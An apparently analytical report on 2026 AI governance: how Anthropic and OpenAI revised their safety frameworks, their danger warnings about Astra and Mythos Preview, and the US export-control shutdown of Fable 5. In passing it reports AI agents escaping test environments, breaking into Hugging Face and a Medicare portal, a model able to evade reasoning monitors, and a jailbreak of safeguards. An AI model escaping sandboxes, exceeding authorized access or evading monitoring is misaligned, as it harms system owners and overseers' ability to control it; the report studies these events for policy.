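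A second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, makes it harder for OpenAI to loosen the Critical level quietly. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European law, and it defines the top tier of cyber risk in almost the same words as the Critical threshold. OpenAI commits to publishing any material change to this document within 30 days, with reasons. The company could still redefine Critical in one framework alone, but readers could then compare the two definitions.

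### Google DeepMind and Meta

Under some frameworks, a rival's release can make a model count as less dangerous even though neither its abilities nor the framework's text has changed. Google DeepMind's framework makes allowance for what public models can already do, and Meta's framework of February 2025 asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to cause a catastrophe. This logic is sound for a single decision, because publishing a weapon recipe again does less harm than publishing it the first time. Over several years, though, the least careful developer can raise everyone's effective threshold without the change appearing in any changelog.

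In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, a subject that OpenAI had removed from its main list of tracked dangers five months earlier. But the Future of Life Institute found that companies including Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped a pledge to pause. Google DeepMind's changes are harder to match to the progress of a particular model than Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

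### Do the changes come at convenient moments?

| Date | Change | Effect | How close a model was |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic demotes its self-copying threshold and adds one for AI research | Mixed | Seven months before ASL-3 took effect |
| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | Less than two months before ASL-3 took effect |
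| April 2025 | OpenAI adds its clause about rivals | Loosened | About three months before its first High rating |
| May 2025 | Anthropic leaves more insiders out of its security standard | Loosened | The month ASL-3 took effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic turns its strictest safeguards into recommendations and adds Risk Reports | Loosened, with more disclosure | Two weeks after it said the AI research threshold was getting hard to rule out |
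| April 2026 | Anthropic settles what doubled progress means | Clarified, at the harder reading | Seven months before it declared the threshold met |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's trust gains power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tightened | Not tied to a threshold |
| July 2026 | Anthropic requires progress to be faster than in the past, not just faster than without AI | Loosened | Four months before it declared the threshold met |
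| August 2026 | OpenAI announces a rewrite | Unknown | Eleven days after it could not rule out the Critical level |

Most of the changes came shortly before a model reached a threshold. This timing fits the cynical explanation that companies relax a rule when it is about to constrain them. It fits equally well with the innocent explanation that nobody can tell a threshold is badly worded until a model comes close enough for people to argue about whether it has crossed. OpenAI points out that it wrote its framework "well before" its models had such abilities.

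The direction of the changes helps separate the two explanations. If developers were only learning, they should find thresholds too lax about as often as too strict. The loosening mostly concerns what a company must achieve before it goes ahead, such as how secure its weights must be or how much AI must speed up research, while the tightening mostly concerns what it must write down and who may review it. New thresholds are the main exception, and Anthropic added its two well before it announced that any model had reached them. The sample is small and comes entirely from two companies. Still, the pattern fits the cynical explanation better, at least until autumn 2026, when both companies announced unwelcome results under thresholds they could have rewritten first.

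A developer whose model is just over a threshold can get the same result by raising the threshold as by reporting that the model fell just short, but a revised threshold is public. Anthropic publishes its changes with the old and new wording side by side, so an official who reads them can see that "below the threshold" means something different in July from what it meant in May. A government that is told only that a model is below the threshold can't tell that the meaning has changed.

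### The dispute over the dropped promise

People who had relied on the promise to pause objected to version 3.0, partly because of what they thought Anthropic had originally promised. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change from inside the company, predicted the anger. Its author acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", but argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

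A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy quite differently in conversation over the previous few years. According to the commenter, they had said at most that the company would revise its policy as it learned what worked, and none had said that the commitments held only if every other company adopted similar ones. More candid wording was available in a passage quoted in the discussion, which suggests that a developer could reserve the right to stop if a rival without such commitments was close to building more capable models. METR has drafted a more detailed version.

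The defence is right that the text included an exception for rivals, but the critics have the stronger argument about credibility. A public promise is a credible signal only if breaking it hurts whoever made it, and this one earned Anthropic trust from people who thought it would hold in the very circumstances in which the company has now withdrawn it. If Anthropic had stated the exception prominently from the start, it would have received less credit for the promise in 2023, but withdrawing it in 2026 would have broken less trust.

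Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply. It says it considered this and rejected it as contrary to the spirit of the policy. That choice deserves some credit, because outsiders would have found a meaningless standard much harder to spot than an openly weakened commitment. In exchange, outsiders get a Risk Report, in which Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, admit when that risk is high in absolute terms, and explain why it is going ahead. The old policy set out what the company would do at a threshold but did not require this overall account.

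GovAI's assessment was mixed. Its analysts thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow. They valued the Risk Reports and the Roadmap, but noted that both still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. They thought that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react, and they feared that some would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. OpenAI had already added its clause about rivals ten months before version 3.0.

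## What followed when developers warned of danger in 2026?

After their most serious warnings of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic delayed models, paused work and limited what they sold. They made nearly every decision themselves, including when to go ahead again. Governments usually learned of a decision after the developer had made it, and in one case nobody told the government for about three months.

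### Astra, from warning to release

OpenAI was already slowing down when it found that Astra might be dangerous. According to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026), the company's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in three weeks, once breaking into Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately lowered the agents' safeguards for the tests. After the break-in, it paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release.

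On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and published this conclusion the next day. A White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* that the company had "voluntarily informed the administration of their plans to delay the release". If that describes the whole message, it left officials with nothing to decide. They were also poorly prepared to act. The administration had briefed some companies that week on a framework for reviewing new models, but the companies still didn't know how long a review would take or who would see the models.

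OpenAI immediately paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet new security controls and began monitoring every use of the model with tools.

On 18 August, OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were still paused and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold. If the automated detectors in its new monitoring system report a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. Otherwise, the company expects them to pause the activity. OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20 per cent of the monitored inference compute, which is the computing used to run models. Constantin called this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because OpenAI does not monitor all its computing.

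Some of this restraint had nothing to do with the warning. On 1 September, OpenAI said that the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face break-in. The Astra finding led to stricter security for that model, monitoring of all its tool use and at least part of the delay to its release. OpenAI had held back the large training run for future versions of Astra until it had set higher standards for the training environment, and it restarted the run on 28 August.

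Four days later, OpenAI announced in a single post that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after the designation. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first and that paying customers would follow "in the coming days".

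OpenAI reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, with vetted defenders to follow. This substantially restricted the standard version, which completed 2.4 per cent of a set of tasks that involve proving a software flaw is exploitable, while the version for vetted defenders completed 92 per cent, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). In Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, the company acknowledged that the limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems.

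No government appears to have approved the release. OpenAI mentioned no approval in its 1 September announcement or in its *Safety overview* (2026), the summary it published on release day. In the system card, it attributed the release decision to its own leadership, informed by its Safety Advisory Group.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested how well humans can monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning. Astra followed instructions about what to put in that reasoning in 93 per cent of samples, compared with 48 per cent for its predecessor. The institute concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it did so. The institute had limited time and could not finish testing Astra as an agent. Monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on for the release, so finishing those tests would have been useful, but the institute had no power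 to insist on more time. OpenAI published the institute's finding and released the model.

### Did OpenAI do what its framework required?

OpenAI followed most of its Preparedness Framework, but it never halted all development of Astra.

| What the framework set out | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until it has specified safeguards for that level | Paused work that failed its new controls and continued the rest |
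| Reduce the risk during development, whatever its plans for release | Added stricter isolation, encryption and monitoring |
| Expect to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced a rewrite but designated Astra under the old text |
| Leave the final decision to the company's leadership, advised by an internal group | Did so |
| Publish test results and reasons for major releases | Published a system card on release day |

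OpenAI can defend its handling of the halt. On 7 August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and under its framework staff should start work on safeguards as soon as a model seems likely to cross a threshold. By the time OpenAI designated the model Critical, it judged the safeguards ready, so on this reading the duty to halt arose and ended on the same day.

However, OpenAI controlled both dates. A developer that can choose when to declare a model Critical can finish its safeguards first and never have to stop work. That order may be sensible, since the aim is to have safeguards rather than to stop work, but it leaves outsiders with little to check. The framework had no detailed standard for Critical safeguards, so OpenAI applied only its general test of whether they were sufficient. The published account is also a summary of an internal report, and OpenAI removed details that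 might help attackers.

OpenAI's assessment of the danger looks more candid. Irregular, a private security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one set of tests, against 34 for its predecessor, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Because the definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, this gave OpenAI some evidence for the more convenient rating of High. OpenAI's own experts found that Astra could break into a hardened browser and operating system in a laboratory, and OpenAI based its rating on that result. In Crawford and Sobel's model, OpenAI would be a sender close to a cut-off that chose the message likely to bring more scrutiny.

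The company also controls staffing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for these assessments. OpenAI disputes the report and says the team still exists.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had already held back a model in April, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, roughly 50 according to Glitchwire, so that they could secure their software. Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Credits cost a developer less than their face value, so Anthropic probably lost more from the sales it gave up.

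Epoch AI, an outside research organisation that tracks AI progress, later found that the warning was at least partly right. Its review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not establish how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice.

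Circlo reports that U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, flagged Mythos as a potential risk. Particle.news' *U.S. Will Test Frontier AI Before Release as Security Reviews Expand* links CAISI's May testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to concern about the model. If the connection is real, Anthropic's warning gave a government agency better information about three other companies without any new law, but the evidence for it is little more than the timing.

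About a week after Anthropic announced its restricted release, OpenAI released its own cybersecurity model. OpenAI also limited access to vetted professionals, but planned to expand it from a few hundred people to several thousand. There is no evidence that Anthropic's announcement caused OpenAI's release.

Anthropic's restraint lasted about two months. In June, the company put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Its head of product management told Axios that Anthropic was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release. As with Astra, the company that imposed the restriction also decided when it had done enough to relax the restriction.

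### The Medicare breach

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the Australian government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Australia lost about three months in which it could have responded to the breach. How badly this reflects on OpenAI depends on when the company discovered the breach. If OpenAI knew in June, it withheld news of the intrusion from the government whose systems were affected. If it found the breach in old records shortly before September, the fault lay mainly in its monitoring. The second explanation is plausible, because OpenAI admitted in August that it had not been monitoring every run in which its models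 used tools.

The cheap-talk argument fits this case poorly. A prompt notice would have been useful even if Australia had no power over OpenAI, because a government can still close a hole in its own portal, check what an intruder saw and tell the people affected. The harm came from the lack of notice, and a voluntary system cannot remedy that when the developer doesn't know what its agents have done or prefers not to tell.

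### Weaknesses in cryptography

OpenAI and Anthropic also told the US government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps communications and payments secure. In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American codes and breaks foreign ones, had asked the companies to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the agency also wanted them to limit further work to a small team coordinating with it.

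On 5 December, the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), in which they announced no pause. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, they had restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

Of the four cases, this one is closest to what the cheap-talk argument describes. Officials apparently took the notice seriously enough to ask for something specific, and the companies publicly offered less. But a company can pause without announcing it, and the discussions may not be over. The companies also did not defy an order, because the NSA had only made a request.

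The public might not have been safer if the NSA had got its way. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies. An agency that breaks codes may also have its own reasons for wanting a weakness kept secret. Binding authority would have let the government enforce its preference whether or not that preference was a good one.

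| Case | Who heard, and how soon | What the developer gave up | What the government did or could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | The public within a day of OpenAI's conclusion, and the White House no later than that day | Up to four weeks before release, some paused work, extra computing, and open sale of the strongest cyber functions | The White House acknowledged the notice; Britain's institute ran limited tests |
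| Mythos Preview | Selected organisations and the public, in April | About two months of general sales, and up to $100 million in credits | US officials voiced concern; CAISI arranged to test three more companies' models |
| Medicare breach | The Australian government, about three months later | Nothing known | Australia could have checked and secured the portal sooner |
| Cryptography | The US government, before the press reports of December | Wider access to the findings, but no announced pause | The NSA reportedly asked for a pause |

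### Were the warnings cheap?

The companies backed their warnings about Astra and Mythos Preview with costly actions, so the warnings were not cheap talk in the game theorists' sense. OpenAI delayed a flagship product, paid for extra computing and sold a restricted version. On 28 September it went further and decided not to release an updated model, GPT-6.1 Astra (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). A company that was only advertising its models' power would have been more likely to sell the update.

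It is hard to measure how much the finding hurt OpenAI, though. The company had not announced a release date for Astra before the warning, so outsiders can't tell whether the finding delayed it by four weeks or by a few days. OpenAI described the "great cost and delays" of its new security but gave no sum. Some of that expense resulted from the Hugging Face break-in, so OpenAI would have incurred it without any finding about Astra. The danger was also partly good publicity. Two days after the Critical designation, OpenAI's president launched the model by telling reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence).

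A more serious difficulty is that the companies changed their conduct because of what they found, while the cheap-talk argument is about telling the government. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a Critical model whether or not the company notified officials. According to the White House official, OpenAI told the administration about a delay it had already planned. It might have delayed Astra for just as long without telling officials. The public announcement probably had more effect than the private notice, because customers, staff and journalists would have noticed if OpenAI had then rushed the model out.

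The Astra case is therefore evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves, which in the model discussed earlier can serve a government better than if it acted on vague messages. It is weaker evidence that notifying a government does any good. The clearest practical benefit went to software maintainers outside government, who could start repairs without anyone's permission once OpenAI reported the flaws Astra had found during testing.

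The argument that the warnings were cheap talk rests on who made the decisions. OpenAI judged how dangerous Astra was, designed the controls, restarted its largest training run before announcing the Critical designation, decided the safeguards were sufficient and chose the release date. Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview. Both companies may have judged well, but no step required a government's agreement, and none would have if either company had judged badly or given in to pressure from a rival. The sacrifices the companies made don't protect anyone from an honest mistake.

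### Why this was not a clean test

A clean test of the cheap-talk argument would need a developer that warns a government it knows can't act. After June 2026, no American developer could be sure its own government couldn't act, because the Commerce Department had used export controls to force Anthropic to take two of its best models offline.

OpenAI also came under government pressure that month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that officials asked it to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI first released the model to 20 partners, and the government approved access "customer by customer", according to a Sam Altman memo quoted in Quartz (2026). Altman told staff that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer officials' questions while CAISI tested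 the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared the model for wide release.

OpenAI issued its first warning about Astra 30 days later. It had good reason to expect that officials would take an interest in a more dangerous model, and that a delay it designed itself would be less painful than one they imposed. The White House official's use of the word "voluntarily" doesn't rule out government pressure. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI also described the restricted launch of GPT-5.6 as voluntary, although the administration had pushed for it.

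An outside observer could not tell from a delay alone whether a developer feared the Commerce Department or feared what its model might do. Suppose that a month's delay costs a developer 10, that a forced withdrawal after release costs it 30, and that the delay would prevent the withdrawal. A developer with no concern for safety would still delay if it thought the chance of a withdrawal was above one in three.

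The threat could also have discouraged OpenAI from warning officials, since a warning draws their attention to a model they might then restrict. OpenAI warned them anyway, which suggests it was being candid, unless it expected officials to learn about Astra's abilities regardless, for instance through CAISI's tests.

Mythos Preview is a better test because Anthropic restricted it about two months before the June order. Anthropic gave up sales even though no federal agency had yet forced a frontier developer to withdraw a model over its capabilities. It may have feared lawsuits or future regulation, or valued its reputation for caution, so even this case doesn't establish its motives. But it does show that a developer can give up sales to back a warning before a government has shown that it will intervene.

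The cryptography case suggests that the threat had limits. By December, both companies knew from experience that the US government could hold back their models, yet in public they still gave the NSA less than it had reportedly asked for.

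## Can a government act on a warning without a law made for it?

In June 2026, the US government acted on a warning by using export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline. Congress wrote those controls to keep sensitive goods and technology out of foreign hands, not to regulate AI releases. This makes it hard to argue that the US government has no power to act on a danger notification. But the warning came from Amazon rather than the developer, and officials withdrew the order after 18 days with its legality still in doubt.

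### The voluntary route

Ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a much less strict, voluntary system. Under the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer could ask whether its model qualified, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help officials choose those partners. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says lobbying had reportedly shortened the access period from 90 days.

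The order expressly states that this part of it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It sets no penalty for a developer that does not take part, and it gives no agency a new power to delay a model that does badly in the tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says this arrangement could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

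Executive Order 14409 weakens the first premise of the cheap-talk argument, because the NSA, rather than the developer, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to an analysis in Just Security, the government benchmark is a solid basis for a mandatory system, but the administration's unwillingness to make it binding undermines it. The president could not have made it binding on his own, however. According to another Just Security analysis, a compulsory permit scheme would need a statute, and courts would otherwise block it immediately.

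The disclaimer also limits only what agencies can base on one section of the order, and a later clause preserves whatever authority they already have under other laws. The Commerce Department could therefore use export controls ten days later without contradicting the text, even though the text had given a different impression.

### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a general-use version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block help with hacking. Within days, researchers at Amazon found a way round the safeguards, known as a jailbreak, and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, adding that the cyber capabilities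 of every developer's frontier models worried him.

Other accounts differ on how accidental this was. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Politico* source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

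On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could use either model. It faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

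Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, and Anthropic found that other public models could discover them too. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly his "AI czar", gave the administration's side in a post on X. He said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the risk and refused to fix the jailbreak, and that the administration had then reluctantly issued the controls (Albergotti, *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026).

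Many outside security specialists sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Nearly 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions (Bracy, *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*). They said Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but not uniquely good.

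The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Albergotti reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said the White House never raised this with it. Herrera and Nolan describe a *Washington Post* report that trust had already broken down over who could use Mythos. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. The NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's call may have determined when officials issued an order that some of them already wanted.

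The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). He exempted a list of organisations, as well as their foreign employees and Anthropic's. On 30 June, the department lifted the remaining restrictions on both models, and by the next day the public could use Fable 5 again.

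During those 18 days, officials gave different accounts of what would end the ban. Sacks said Anthropic had to fix the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios, in *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Anthropic could only wait for the government to do that. It could work on fixing the jailbreak, although many security experts think no current model can resist every jailbreak.

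### Whose warning did officials act on?

Anthropic had told the government several times that it planned to release Fable 5, and officials had not objected, according to a source close to the company. Anthropic itself says in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the government explicitly approved the release. Before the launch, the company, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards by attacking them.

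These contacts conveyed reassurance, so they were not danger notifications. Still, officials did not object to the developer's repeated notices, while a phone call from Amazon led to a shutdown in about a day. The events of June 2026 are therefore good evidence that American officials will act on a warning about a model, but weak evidence that they will act on a developer's warning about its own model.

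Officials had some reason to take Amazon seriously. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose if its report damaged the company. But Amazon also builds its own AI models, and Jassy may not have expected such drastic consequences. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* asks whether the government now has a kill switch it can use whenever a vulnerability surfaces, regardless of who makes the claim. Vulnerabilities are common in all software, and a rival could have strong reasons to report one.

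Anthropic's own earlier warnings did have an effect, but Sacks used them against the company. For two months Anthropic had said publicly that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts that on 10 June Amodei published an essay calling Mythos the "emblematic example" of the threat frontier models pose to national security. Three days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks complained that a laboratory that presented itself as putting safety first, and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, was now calling a way into that weapon "not serious". He wrote that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

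The charge of inconsistency is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic had said the model was dangerous without safeguards and acceptable with them, and a company can believe both. The real dispute was about how well the safeguards worked, and there too the company's candour hurt it. When it released Fable 5, Anthropic said that every safeguard in the industry could be partly bypassed and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak one day. An administration official then told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had distributed the model anyway.

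Some critics of Anthropic thought it had brought the order on itself. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, wrote "One reaps what one sows" and blamed Amodei's "fear mongering". If he is right, warnings that Anthropic could repeat freely did change what a government was willing to do, contrary to the cheap-talk argument. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Nolan, said the order could discourage developers from being open with the government.

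### Was using Fable 5 an export?

Commerce's authority depended on an unusual reading of export law, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines. The department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, usually by naming the customers, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

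| What Commerce had to show | What it relied on | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A purpose that the rules cover | A rule about military-intelligence uses by a set of countries including Russia, China and Venezuela | The order covered all foreign nationals, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use |
| A technology it can control | A power in the Export Control Reform Act to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security | The regulations exempt software that is already widely disseminated |
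| An export | The "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's country | A user of Fable 5 sees the model's answers but never its weights or code |

The problem in the last row is the most serious. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also classed cloud computing as a service outside these regulations, and people use Fable 5 in much the same way, by sending a request to a remote computer and getting a reply.

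Commerce could argue that a model's replies give the technology away, because a rival can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies one.

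Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal framework "facially plausible". He suggested that the models' answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to develop hacking tools. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular kinds of answer. Rozenshtein also pointed out that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted that existing law covered it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

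Other existing powers fit no better. The Commerce Department might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but the administration had rescinded the rule that would have created a category for model weights. The emergency law behind American sanctions already covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred the government from using it to control "informational materials", which may well include an AI model's answers.

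Anthropic obeyed the order and negotiated. Another company, Legion Legaltech, sued on 23 June, arguing that providing cloud access to a model is not a release. Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later. The government therefore obtained compliance without having to establish that the order was lawful.

A developer in Anthropic's position can't easily wait for a court. Anthropic had minutes to decide and faced criminal penalties if it chose wrongly, and winning later would not have brought back the lost sales. So even a legally weak power can stop a model for a few weeks. The power is much less certain to hold for months if the company fights it, and a company has more reason to fight when the model is worth more.

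Export law also applies only to foreigners, and Lutnick's order kept American customers from using the models only because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from foreign customers. Rozenshtein thinks the law applies most clearly to the model weights, but controlling those would mainly affect a developer's foreign researchers, including people needed to repair the fault. It would not prevent American employees from training a dangerous model or using it inside the company. This is a large gap because a developer may discover the danger before release, as OpenAI did with Astra.

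### A request and an unpublished framework

The restriction on GPT-5.6 came closer to what a danger notification is supposed to achieve, because a developer told officials what its model could do, and they asked for a more cautious release and got one for 12 days. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch on 26 June. PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems* cites a *Politico* report that OpenAI had not intended to restrict the model until the White House asked.

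Officials issued no order to OpenAI, and they hardly needed to, since OpenAI had seen Anthropic lose two models two weeks earlier. The request had practical advantages over the Fable 5 order. Officials made it before the model's public release, so no hospital or software company lost a tool it was already using, and they could ask for something milder than a shutdown. But a request leaves no decision for anyone to challenge. Commerce's letter to Anthropic cited a statute, so Legion Legaltech could argue in court that it did not apply.

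The administration finished its review framework in early August, roughly on the schedule set by Executive Order 14409, and kept it secret. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the June order had by then made the framework "voluntary" in name only, because every developer knew what might happen if it refused. Several senators wrote to ask the administration for information about the framework.

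Classifying the tests is reasonable, because they might show an attacker what to aim for, but hiding the procedure is harder to justify. Outsiders can't find out what result leads officials to ask for a delay, how long they may take, or whether a developer's notice changes anything. The Center for American Progress fears that a president could quietly hold back one company's model while letting a friendlier rival release its own. The Cato Institute (2026), which usually disagrees with the Center about regulation, also fears that the government would use approval before release to punish companies out of political favour. The Fable 5 order had already raised this suspicion, because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute about military uses of its models. Sacks denied that the two were connected.

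### Is an improvised power enough?

One conclusion from June is that the cheap-talk argument is out of date in the United States. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the country "now has the power — and the willingness" to stop a frontier model from spreading. Anyone who sends American officials a warning has to consider that they might act on it. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

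The opposing view is that a power like this can't support a system of warnings. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agrees that the order amounted to a licensing regime but calls it the worst version of one, arbitrary and imposed after release. The Cato Institute observes that the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert-led evaluation. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, complains that officials have only blunt tools and closed-door pressure, with no proportionate remedies for smaller problems.

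The earlier worked example of Crawford and Sobel's model helps to distinguish a blunt power from an arbitrary one. In it, a government that can do nothing has an average loss of 1/3. Suppose the government can now respond with either 0 or 1, but nothing in between. If it knows the danger and shuts down every model above 0.5, its average loss falls to 1/12. If it chooses between 0 and 1 without regard to the danger, its average loss is still 1/3, however often it chooses 1.

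A blunt power has one advantage in this example, because it leaves the developer no way to tell a small lie. A developer with a bias of 1/20 would honestly report whether its model's danger was above 0.55, and the government's average loss would be about 0.086, almost as low as if it knew the danger exactly. A crude power can therefore be well worth having if its use depends on how dangerous the model is, but a power used arbitrarily is no better than none.

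By that standard, the evidence from June is mixed. Officials targeted a model with unusual cyber abilities, and Epoch AI's review of its predecessor supports their concern. But they acted within about a day of a disputed report, and they left alone other models that, according to Anthropic and many security specialists, could do the same things. An administration official defended this to Axios, saying that only models at or above the level of Mythos were a national security threat, and that any such model would have to go through the government first.

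The timing also did harm. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in his country had been piloting the model when it became unavailable. The European Union had gained access to Mythos only days before losing it. Chatham House objects that cutting off foreign safety institutes and allies weakens the shared evidence that governments would need in a crisis. The order left fewer officials able to respond to a danger, because it took a defensive tool away from governments that had no say in the decision.

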